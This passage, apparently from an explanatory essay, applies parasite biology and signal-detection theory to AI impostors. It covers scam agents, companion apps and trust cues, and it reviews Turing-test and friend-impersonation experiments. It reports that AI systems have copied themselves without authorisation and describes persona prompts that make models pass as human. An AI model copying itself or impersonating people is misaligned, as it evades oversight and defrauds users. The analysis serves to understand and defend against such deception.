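An honest assistant may still give bad advice, but a mistake that benefits nobody is not parasitism. The relationship could become parasitic if the company started training the assistant to maximize the time users spend with it instead of its usefulness, as Brooks fears. Spiral personas do not fit any of these cases well, because apparently no operator set out to spread them.

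How much a parasite takes depends partly on whether it needs the same host again. A romance-baiting syndicate can take a victim's savings and move on to someone else. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason not to ruin its customers, but less reason to avoid milder harm that keeps them coming back. *Persona Parasitology* applies similar reasoning to how parasites spread, but the argument here depends only on incentives, like the earlier comparison in the trust game between one large gain and many smaller ones.

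### Designed, not evolved

Natural selection made cuckoo eggs resemble warbler eggs, whereas engineers design language models. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some leave more copies than others, and that copies inherit the differences. AI systems can meet these conditions, because companies produce many versions and build on those that do well. But Boudry and Friederich think this process is closer to dog breeding, mainly because people decide which versions survive. Engineers also make changes for a reason, borrow ideas from other models, and sometimes start from scratch.

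People have bred animals to be obedient, but they have also bred some dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean safe. Similarly, a scam agent may be doing exactly what its operator wants.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels worry that this control will not last. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises their warning that AI systems may soon evolve by natural selection. Any imperfect attempt to contain them would then favour versions that escape, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. They say this copying could allow evolution to begin, although it did not itself result from evolution.

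Boudry responds that AI remains domesticated, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. If agents reproduced on their own and competed for resources, they could become parasites themselves, with no operator directing them. Scams and companion apps can exploit people even when the AI does not reproduce or compete for resources.

The threshold model uses only error rates and payoffs, so it applies however the mimic arose, and the same formula works for a spam filter. Natural selection gives biologists a reason to expect a bird's threshold to be close to the best one, because either the threshold or the bird's ability to learn evolved. But people facing a new kind of fraud may not be close to the best threshold, and only experiments can show how close they are.

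### Operators who change tactics

Unlike a cuckoo, which cannot redesign her egg after a warbler rejects it, a scam operator can read a public warning and rewrite an AI agent's instructions within days. Operators can also try several opening messages and keep the one that gets the most replies.

If most people take 30 days to learn a new warning sign and operators remove it after 40, the sign protects most people for only 10 of those days. If operators change tactics every 20 days, most people never learn a sign in time to use it. The rule for rejecting a partner still holds, but a cue that was informative last month may now have a d′ near zero. Checks that don't rely on recognising the latest trick should last longer.

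An attacker that adapts quickly and deliberately can still lose. Boudry gives the example of computer viruses. Some alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have generally caught up before a virus infected every computer. A software company can update millions of computers at once, whereas a public warning works only if people notice it, remember it and act on it.

### Defences that spread by teaching and law

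Reed warblers can learn from watching their neighbours mob a cuckoo, but people can also publish warnings and make parasitism illegal, so human defences can improve much faster than genes change.

Brown and Brooks argue that hosts need to be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Their example is the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites and dead skin from larger fish but sometimes bites its clients, which may then chase it away or stop visiting. Smartphone users find exploitation harder to detect because companies do not advertise the methods they use to hold attention, and harder to respond to because they need their phones for banking and government services. In the threshold model, this need means that users lose more by rejecting the phone. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice cannot reliably solve the problem, and cite Australia's ban on social media for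 under-age users as an example of the collective action they think it requires.

A badly designed law can remain in force for years, whereas selection works against a poorly set recognition threshold in birds, because a bird with one tends to raise fewer young.

### Exchanges that benefit both sides

Calling AI a parasite also ignores the many exchanges that benefit both the user and the company. The threshold model can account for these exchanges because it includes both genuine partners and mimics.

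The model fits companion apps less well, because the same app may provide comfort and also take time from other relationships. The user has to decide how much to use it, not just whether to accept or reject it. The best time to stop is when another hour would do more harm than good, and users can misjudge that point even though they know they are talking to a machine. The cleaner wrasse is a closer parallel than the cuckoo, because its clients know what it is and benefit from most visits.

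### Which parts of the biology apply to people

The decision rule and the trade-off between errors apply to people because both follow from probabilities and payoffs. The argument for identity signatures also applies, as long as the identifying details stay secret. Part of the rare-enemy argument applies too, because scam operators get far more practice than their victims, but the part about weak natural selection on hosts does not.

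How soon people become suspicious of a new scam depends on things like news coverage, warnings from banks and how quickly operators change their methods, so it can't be predicted from the rate at which Spanish magpies evolved to be stricter.

Claims about equilibrium do not apply to AI agents either. The argument that hosts already respond as well as they can requires a process that moves them towards the best response, and enough time for it to work. With AI agents, the technology, tactics and law may change before people's behaviour settles. If many people trust an impostor, they may be taking a reasonable risk or may not have adapted yet, and only measuring the risks and benefits can distinguish these explanations.

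Boudry is also somewhat reassured that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a host population can survive even if many of its members lose everything.

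## Which cues people trust, and what they cost to produce

A reed warbler checking its eggs needs to know only which ones are its own, but a person judging an informant has to assess two qualities. According to *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a reliable informant must be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. A criminal may use a capable conversational agent, so good evidence of the agent's competence does not help the victim judge the operator's intentions.

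People form these judgements within moments. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated strangers' faces after viewing photographs for either a tenth of a second or as long as they liked. The correlation between quick and slow ratings was 0.73 for trustworthiness and 0.52 for competence. Quick judgements of trustworthiness therefore tend to match slower ones, though both may be wrong.

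### How guarded people are

Sperber and colleagues argue that people constantly monitor what others tell them, usually without noticing. They call this epistemic vigilance and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians pass close to strangers without fear, but they keep track of where everyone is heading and become more careful if someone looks aggressive or distracted. Similarly, a listener tentatively treats a message as true to understand it, while also checking for reasons to doubt it.

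The communication researcher Timothy Levine gave a different account in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014). In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), he explains that people believe what they hear, without considering that it might be a lie, until something triggers suspicion, such as a question about honesty. His favourite example is experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect it.

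People are not much better at spotting lies when researchers ask them to try. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that they average 54% across hundreds of studies, where guessing would give 50%. A warning makes people better at identifying lies but worse at recognising truths, so their overall accuracy hardly changes. In the threshold model, the warning moves the threshold but leaves d′ unchanged. Levine puts the difference between how deceptive liars and honest people seem at about 0.4 standard deviations, which makes it a slightly worse cue than the poor one in the earlier worked example. Most observers misjudge the same individuals, such as smooth liars and awkward honest people. People do much better when they can check facts and consider motives.

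The two theories disagree about what happens before any suspicion arises. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary on his website, Levine credits the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In one of Gilbert's experiments, participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests that belief comes first and doubt takes extra effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had a reason to care about Hopi words. When other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could notice a reason for suspicion if they were not already looking for one.

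Some later findings suggest that people are too suspicious. In an experiment in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, players with weak evidence rejected honest advice from better-informed players on 13% of trials and lost out as a result. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 people, who rejected true information online more often than they accepted false information. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that people also tend to give advice too little weight and attributes this to vigilance.

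These findings do not refute Levine, because the participants may already have had a trigger for suspicion. The players in the advice experiment had conflicting interests. Studies of misinformation usually ask people to judge whether statements are true, and it is hard to measure how suspicious people are without making them suspicious. The undetected research assistants do not refute Sperber and colleagues either, since participants had little to lose by believing them.

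There is indirect evidence that some monitoring of speakers is automatic. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* identifies a pattern of intonation and rhythm that makes a speaker sound both unsure and dishonest, whatever the language, and that seems to catch listeners' attention without deliberate effort. But a listener who notices that someone sounds unreliable has not necessarily detected a lie. Shieber makes this objection to the whole theory of epistemic vigilance in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, where he accepts that people are vigilant but argues that they respond to qualities that have little to do with truth.

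Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, suggest an account that is closer to the threshold model. People may use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise guess that a message is honest, because most messages are. This is the best policy when people can barely tell honest messages from deceptive ones (d′ near zero) and impostors are rare enough.

An impostor's first messages are likely to succeed on any of these accounts. If Levine is right, the impostor only has to avoid raising suspicion, and friendly conversation without a request for money raises little. If Sperber and colleagues are right, people check continuously, but they rely largely on cues that a model can easily produce. *In Trust We Trust* adds that people become more vigilant when they have more at stake, but answering a first message risks little.

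### What makes a partner seem trustworthy

Psychologists often describe impressions of other people in terms of warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied both in a chatbot by instructing Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each. The 58 participants tried all nine combinations and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

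Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by only 0.6. Warmth also made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human-like, while competence had no clear effect on how human-like it seemed. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so a chatbot does not need to be extremely warm to benefit.

Other research, cited in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), found that warmth influences trust in AI more than competence does, and that a warm manner makes people more likely to accept an AI's answer when they are unsure. Kadambi and colleagues may have found a large effect of competence because their least competent chatbot was worse than anything a company would sell. If nearly all chatbots are competent, warmth may do more to distinguish them. The study's participants were also mostly students,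 with an average age of 21, and the exchanges were too short to show how trust develops over weeks.

Another 57 people in the study met chatbots that varied in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed it understood the user's state of mind, but not when it seemed to share the user's feelings, although that made it seem more human-like. This is evidence that responsiveness, or fitting replies to what the other person has said, matters. Employers on Freelancer.com responded to a similar cue when they favoured proposals tailored to their job. Agreement and praise are less reliable ways to win trust. Sun and Wang (2026) found in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* that combining them can backfire.

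People also treat fluency as a sign of truth, because statements that are easy to process feel more believable. In an experiment in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers who had no information about how well sourced a text was rated fluent falsehoods 6.28 on average and true text 5.78. The difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that readers could tell them apart. This comparison alone does not show that fluency convinced them; that would require showing other readers the same falsehoods in clumsy prose.

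Friends usually reveal personal things gradually, and each disclosure invites another. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested whether this works with a machine. In their first study, 322 German-speaking university students spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with what they believed was another student. Either real students or Google's PaLM 2 model had written the partner's answers in advance. Some participants answered small-talk questions and others more personal ones.

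With the personal questions, participants felt closer to the characters written by the model than to the real students. The model's characters wrote more about themselves, their feelings and their relationships, which appears to explain the difference. Because the answers were prepared in advance, neither partner could react to what the participant wrote, so a live agent might have made participants feel even closer. The study measured closeness, though, and people can feel close to someone they wouldn't trust with money.

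Similarity can also increase trust, but the evidence is thin. In *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues (2019) built a voice agent that could copy features of a user's style, including speaking rate, loudness, pronoun use and sentence length. Thirty people talked with a matching or a non-matching version for 15 to 20 minutes. Among people with a considerate style, who pause more and interrupt less, the nine who used the matching agent trusted it more than the five who used the other version trusted theirs. People with a fast, overlapping style did not trust the matching agent more.

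*How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports an experiment with statements about sexual harassment. Most participants who had no background information believed all the statements. Information about a motive to lie made participants more doubtful, except when the statement was of high quality. Telling them that the speaker had no such motive made no difference. An agent with no apparent motive to lie may therefore gain little extra trust, but it avoids a common reason for suspicion.

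Suspicion of a source can also make people reason better. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. They caught more faulty conclusions when the source was a corrupt politician than when it was a respected member of the community, and they judged valid conclusions about equally well from either source. Unlike a general warning about lies, suspicion of the source seems to have increased d′, the ability to tell valid conclusions from faulty ones, perhaps because participants could check the logic for themselves.

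People may also trust someone who spends a lot of time on them, which was once sensible on Freelancer.com, where effort predicted finished work.

### Real qualities that carry less information

All of these cues can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) argues that a language model really is fluent, helpful and free of self-interest, but that these qualities don't mean what they would in a person. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals". Someone who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, whereas a model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. A model also gives up nothing when it helps, unlike a person, who gives up time.

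People have learned to ignore advertisers' claims to be "the best", but Maynard gives several reasons why they may not ignore these cues from a model. Anyone can see that an advertiser's claim is easy to make and that the advertiser wants a sale. A model's answer looks as if it took effort, addresses the reader's own question, and comes from something with no commission to earn. The company behind the model may have plenty to gain, but the reader doesn't see it in the conversation.

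The argument is most convincing for answers from a single model, because its right and wrong answers read alike. When people compare different models, better writing may still go with better answers. Maynard also limits the argument to AI designed to be useful and leaves deliberate manipulation aside. It seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent posing as a person, because the victim does not know that these cues no longer mean what they usually do.

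Maynard says that the hypothesis has not been tested directly, but some existing evidence bears on its predictions. One prediction is that people give AI-written text more credibility for its fluency than they would give equally fluent human writing. The readers' failure to separate fluent falsehoods from true text is consistent with this, but that result does not compare AI with human writing. Maynard also suggests testing whether hedges and hesitations in a model's answers would make people less credulous.

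Maynard also predicts that people who let AI evaluate things for them will become less critical. He cites a study of 666 people in which heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but notes that less critical people may simply use AI more. He expects people to miss flattery more often when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. Sun and Wang's result suggests that users notice some AI flattery, though Sun and Wang did not compare it with human flattery.

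Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable because they use AI more, are confident that they would notice a problem, and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Evidence from Freelancer.com suggests the opposite. Cui and colleagues found that the value of tailored letters fell immediately, and fell more among experienced employers, who seem to have learned quickly to trust the cue less. But these employers were hiring people rather than consulting an AI, had money at stake, and saw many letters. Someone who receives one convincing message from an impostor has much less chance to learn.

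Levine applies his own theory to AI in *Automated Trust* (2026), which opens with students who used references that an AI had invented. He thinks people do not consider whether a machine's output is true unless something prompts them to. Maynard has much the same practical worry but thinks the model's qualities actively reassure people, whereas Levine thinks people need no reassurance.

### What each cue costs

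The table compares what it takes for a person to produce each cue with what it takes for a model. The entries are judgements based on the argument so far, not measurements.

| Cue | Cost to a person | Cost to a model | What still ties it to trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Attention, and the risk that someone will exploit it | Almost none | Nothing in the words themselves |
| Competence | Years of learning | Little per answer | A correct answer shows ability but not good intentions |
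| Fluency | Practice, and thought about the subject | Almost none | Very little, because errors can read as smoothly as facts |
| Responsiveness | Careful reading, for one partner at a time | Processing the conversation again before each reply | It shows that the partner used the message, not that anyone cares |
| Gradual self-disclosure | Embarrassment, and secrets that others could misuse | Almost none, because it can invent a past | Only details that someone else can confirm |
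| Similarity | Little, since people partly copy each other without trying | Almost none | Only a shared background that one can check |
| Apparent lack of self-interest | Giving up a possible gain | None | How the operator makes money, which the user may not know |
| Time spent | Hours that the person could have used for something else | A small charge for computing | Nothing, unless a person clearly spent the time |

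The small charge for computing varies with the model and with how much of the conversation it has to process. Companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The following estimate uses round, illustrative figures, and its prices do not come from any company's price list.

- The agent and the person each send 50 messages a day for a week, and each message is about 40 words, or 50 tokens.
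- Before every reply, the model processes 1,000 tokens of instructions and either the whole conversation so far or only its latest 4,000 tokens.
- A cheap model costs $0.50 per million tokens it reads and $2 per million it writes. An expensive one costs ten times as much.
- A human worker needs 90 seconds to read each message and write a reply, which comes to 8.75 hours for the week.

| Who writes the replies | Cost for the week |
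|---|---|
| Cheap model, recent messages only | $0.90 |
| Cheap model, whole conversation | $3 |
| Expensive model, recent messages only | $9 |
| Expensive model, whole conversation | $33 |
| Worker paid $2 an hour | $17.50 |
| Worker paid $15 an hour | $131 |

Nearly all of the model's cost comes from reading, because it processes the whole conversation before each reply. In the week, the agent writes only 17,500 tokens, which cost less than four cents with the cheap model, but it reads about 6.5 million. An operator can reduce the amount of reading by giving the model a short summary of older messages, and companies often charge less for text the model has recently processed.

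The cheapest option costs about 1/150 as much as the worker paid $15 an hour. But the most expensive costs more than the worker paid $2 an hour, and a criminal compound that uses forced labour may pay its workers even less. The saving in long relationships therefore depends heavily on whom the model replaces. The estimate excludes what compounds spend on housing, training and guarding their workers, as well as the cost of the accounts, phone numbers and means of receiving money that any operator needs.

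The difference is clearer at the start of a relationship. An opening conversation with ten replies costs less than one cent with the cheap model, compared with $3.75 for the worker on $15 an hour. Most attempts fail early, and an operator using the cheap model can afford far more failures.

### Cues that stay costly

Some cues, such as physical presence, remain hard to produce because they depend on something outside the conversation. A person can be in only one place at a time, and someone who turns up in person can be recognised later. An operator could hire an actor to meet the victim, but would have to pay for every meeting and trust the actor to keep quiet. Presence therefore limits how many people one operator can deceive at once, though it does not prove honesty, since con artists do meet their victims.

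A shared history is good evidence if it began before the contact and includes things an outsider could not find out. It also gives both sides a reputation to protect, as Sperber and colleagues point out. Weeks of daily chat may feel like the same kind of history, but an operator can buy a week of chat for a few dollars, by the estimate above, and can then abandon the invented character without losing a reputation.

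Money at stake is a reliable signal of trustworthiness only if it exceeds what a cheat could gain, as in the trust game. A $100 gift is weak evidence about someone who may hope to take $10,000. A deposit of more than $10,000 would be much better evidence if a neutral third party held it and would give it to the victim if the partner cheated. An honest partner would get the deposit back, so the signal need not cost them much.

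A friend's word about a new contact is useful because the friend has a reputation to lose and can answer questions. Reputation scores on Freelancer.com work similarly. A stranger's recommendation is much weaker evidence, since an operator can write it with the same model that writes the messages. Even a real friend may have been fooled by the same impostor, so it matters whether the friend has met the contact in person or only exchanged messages.

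## Experiments on telling a language model from a person

A language model can produce nearly all the cues people rely on, so they should find it hard to tell a model from a person. Researchers measure this difficulty with the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then decides which is the person. The test measures mimicry directly, though people have argued for decades about what it shows about intelligence.

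### A machine that seemed more human than people did

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. Each interrogator held two side-by-side chats for up to five minutes, one with a machine and one with another participant. Some models received only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a poor mimic. They later repeated the test with a 15-minute limit.

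| Machine | Time limit | Games in which interrogators took it for the human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% | −0.3 |
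| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% | −0.2 |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | 1.4 |

The last column follows from the percentages. A choice between two partners involves no threshold, because the interrogator simply picks whichever seems more human. If each partner's suspiciousness varies with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two partners has a standard deviation of √2. The interrogator therefore picks the real person with probability

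Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. Against GPT-4.5 with a persona, interrogators picked the real person in 27% of games. Since Φ(−0.613) is 0.27, d′ is −0.613 × √2, or about −0.87. The average person looked more like a machine than the machine did.

A negative d′ means that the interrogators' impressions were misleading, not just useless as they would be at a d′ of zero. An interrogator who knew this could have won 73% of the games by choosing the partner who seemed less human as the human. This strategy would not work for long outside the laboratory, because an operator could change the persona.

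Jones and Bergen attribute the result to the way interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The human participants had no character to play, and they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

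The persona mattered more than the choice of model. It doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, and without it GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. The newer GPT-5 did somewhat worse than GPT-4.5, though the longer games make the comparison uncertain. A more capable model is therefore not automatically a better mimic, but an operator can make it a better one with a page of instructions.

Tests on other tasks have produced similar results. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation and describing pictures.

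### Evidence that interrogators missed

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Questions about the weather or what it is like to be human were among the least useful. Models can answer such questions easily because they learn from a great deal of text about human experiences, such as love and the feel of wind on one's face.

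Interrogators were right most often when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The most accurate reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned how directly a partner handled questions and whether the partner was ignorant of something an AI would know. Interrogators who knew about language models or frequently used chatbots were not consistently more accurate.

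The conversations contained better evidence than people used. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of transcripts from these games to automated judges. The human interrogators had judged 55% of these pairs correctly. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78% correctly, and GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns typical of machine-written text, judged 89% correctly. These results correspond to a d′ of about 0.2 for people and 1.8 for GPTZero. Personas reduced people's accuracy from 69% to 40% and Claude's from 96% to 59%, but made little difference to GPTZero's.

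GPTZero picked out ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude did so every time. Like the robins that rejected brown eggs and kept blue-green ones, GPTZero can miss a mimic that differs in an unfamiliar way. Its high score also depended on having a real person's messages to compare, and it was right about 77% of the time when it had to label each conversation separately. All the best automated judges were newer than the models they judged, so they may have learned from those models' writing.

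Some obvious differences between people's messages and models' messages are easy to remove. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and several small language models chatted in groups of four. The people averaged 5.3 words per message, less than a third of the models' average, and made about twice as many spelling mistakes. An operator can tell a model to write short messages with occasional typos.

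### Whether more effort helps

Interrogators in the 15-minute games exchanged nearly three times as many messages as those in the five-minute games, but still did no better than chance against the two models with personas. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure does not explain their results.

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) think such tests are still too easy for the machine. They criticise Jones and Bergen for not paying interrogators extra for correct answers and for having participants alternate between interrogating and being interrogated. Their own experiment used one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two versions of the test. In the simple version, the interrogator chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the other, the interrogator had five minutes to compare the model with a person, and the interrogator and that person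 both earned a bonus if the interrogator chose correctly.

| Instructions to the model | Correct in the simple version | Correct in the paired version |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 | 27 of 29 |
| Human persona | 18 of 41 | 22 of 31 |

People did much better in the paired version, but it added a bonus, extra time and a comparison with a real person, and these figures don't separate their effects. The simple version also had no human partners, so someone who called every partner a machine would have scored 100%.

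Rahimov and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharon Temtsin and others in which people had no time limit and identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. So people can catch some models under good conditions. But a model with one billion parameters is a very weak mimic, and nobody has yet shown that a bonus would be enough for interrogators to identify a strong model with a good persona. Jones and Bergen suggest testing higher stakes, expert interrogators and practice with feedback.

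### Judging one partner at a time

Someone who receives a message from a stranger usually has no real person to compare it with. They have to decide how human the message must seem before they accept that a person wrote it, and they can mistake a language model for a person or a person for a language model.

The largest test of this kind was a 2023 online game called "Human or Not?", in which over 1.5 million people chatted with an unknown partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Di Maio and colleagues report that players were right in 68% of chats overall but only 60% of chats with bots. These rates would mean that players correctly identified about 76% of humans if half the partners were bots, or about 72% if a third were. They therefore mistook roughly a quarter of humans for bots, which would give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.8 to 1.0. Rahimov and colleagues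 note that some players pretended to be bots, which probably caused some of these mistakes.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of chats and real people to be human in only 66%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4.

People seem to do better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), they correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine and 70% of those between two people, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. These figures concern only whether a voice belongs to a machine, so they don't show how well people would detect a clone of a relative's voice, where a listener also has to judge whether it sounds like one particular person.

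### Recognising a particular person

An impostor who poses as a friend has to imitate a specific person rather than people in general. Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game to test this. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two people they know. One is the target, who behaves normally, and the other pretends to be the target. They discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, because asking about last year's birthday present would immediately expose the impersonator.

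The researchers first had ten groups of three friends play without any AI. Interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is close enough to half that they may have been guessing. The d′ is about 0.2, but the data also fit values from about −0.4 to 0.9. Friendship may not help much here, because the impersonator knows the target too. Interrogators were wrong in all three rounds in the closest-knit group, but always right in the next two closest groups.

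Players said that they relied on how the target writes, what the target is like and facts about the target's life. Most groups used four cues in particular:

- choice of words
- typos, unusual spellings and emojis
- signs of diligence or responsibility
- signs of sociability

The researchers then built an AI impersonator of the paper's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and drew on 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. Each call to the model cost 3.9 cents. The other players were 20 of his friends, who had known him for two to 13 years and did not know that an AI was taking part.

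In ten rounds, the AI and a friend both imitated the author, and the interrogator chose the AI in seven. In 20 other rounds, the AI played against the author himself, and the interrogator chose the author in 13. Neither result differs reliably from chance, which by the usual statistical standard would have required nine out of ten or 15 out of 20. If friends can pick out the author 65% of the time, a study would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of showing it. In the 20 rounds he played against the AI, the author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

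Friends who noticed something wrong often said the imitation was overdone. The AI used too many emojis and said one of the author's catchphrases too early. It also did not respond when a friend called it incompetent, whereas the author would have argued. One friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI had seen the same exchange but did not pick up on it.

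Such a memory marks one individual, as an egg signature does, but someone's old messages may give it away.

### Friends, strangers and frequent texters

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared how friends and strangers judged imitations of one volunteer. They built several imitations from ten years of private messages, using a small model called Qwen2.5-7B. The judges were seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years and five strangers. For each of 60 questions, they were given the volunteer's real reply and several imitations, and ranked them by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

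The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any of the imitations. The strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the imitations to the real reply. They did not know how the volunteer writes, so they presumably chose whatever sounded most plausible. The study is small, with one volunteer and 12 judges, and ranking written replies is different from questioning someone. Still, it suggests that a person whom strangers find convincing online may not convince their own friends, and that someone who convinces their friends may not convince strangers.

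A larger experiment shows that knowing someone is not always enough to tell them from an AI imitation. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 participants held over a thousand three-minute chats, each with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person. The AIs imitated 12 people in all. The best imitation was a small Llama model that the researchers had trained further on the person's messages and connected to a store of memories. Participants accepted it as the real person in 44% of chats and accepted the actual person in 71%, so d′ was about 0.7. Models did worse when the researchers gave them only instructions, memories and a sample of the person's messages, without further training. Participants accepted the best of these, a version of Claude, in 25% of chats, for a d′ of 1.2.

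An impostor would need little training data. A Llama model trained on 500 examples did as well as Claude, and Shi and colleagues estimate that the computing for such an impersonation costs under $5.

All the judges knew the person, so this experiment cannot show whether friends do better than strangers. Judges who texted the person more often were more accurate, while siblings and close friends who rarely did had trouble. Familiarity with how someone writes, rather than closeness, protected people. A parent who normally talks to a son by phone may therefore have trouble judging a text message from him.

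The questions that worked best were about the present, such as where the person was, what the conditions were there or what had happened in the recent Super Bowl halftime show. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work. But the models in this experiment had no access to current information, which operators can easily supply. Jones and Bergen put recent news into their models' instructions, and asking those models about the weather was one of the least effective strategies. An agent with access to the news would still have to invent what the real person was doing that afternoon, but a friend could catch the invention only by checking another source.

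### How often people reject the real partner

In a paired test, an interrogator who mistakes the machine for the human also mistakes the human for the machine. Interrogators made both errors in 185 of 254 games against GPT-4.5 with a persona. The tests with one partner at a time separate the two errors.

| Test | Real people judged to be machines | Machines judged to be human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
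| "Human or Not?" (estimated from the overall figures) | 24–28% | 40% | 0.8–1.0 |
| Earlier GPT-4 experiment by Jones and Bergen | 34% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Best imitation of an acquaintance, from Shi and colleagues | 29% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Spoken dialogues, from *Human or Machine?* | 30% | 16% | 1.5 |

In all four experiments, people who were looking for machines rejected about a quarter to a third of the real people. Di Maio and colleagues may have found something similar in their group chats. They report a recall of 0.658, which would mean that people failed to recognize about a third of the humans. But the paper's text applies this figure to humans and a caption applies it to AIs, so it isn't reliable.

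The experiment by Shi and colleagues also shows where people set their threshold. About 72% of the partners were AIs, and participants could have noticed that most were, because they learned the truth after each chat. Across all the models, they rejected about 71% of the AIs and 29% of the real people, which puts their threshold almost exactly halfway between the two averages. That would be the best threshold if half the partners were AIs and both errors were equally bad. With 72% AIs and equally bad errors, the best threshold would have meant rejecting about 60% of the real people. The gap agrees with the laboratory finding that people adjust their thresholds too little.

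### People who are not looking for a machine

Participants in most of these tests knew that a machine might be present, and in the paired tests they knew that exactly one partner was a machine. Outside the laboratory, few people wonder whether a friend's message came from a program. The share of impostors that people would catch in daily life depends on their threshold for judging that a message came from a machine, as well as on the d′ measured in a test.

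Rejecting 30% of real friends would be too many for everyday life. If a person wrongly suspected only 2% of them, they would catch only about 8% of the imitations at the d′ of 0.7 from the acquaintance experiment, and about 29% even at the d′ of 1.5 for speech.

The Personal Imitation Game offers limited evidence about people who are less alert to AI, because its players expected a human impersonator. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. That figure may be too high, because the question suggests the answer and players in a game about impersonation were already on guard. The researchers also have no comparable figure for rounds without an AI, so some of the six might have suspected a machine even if none had been playing.

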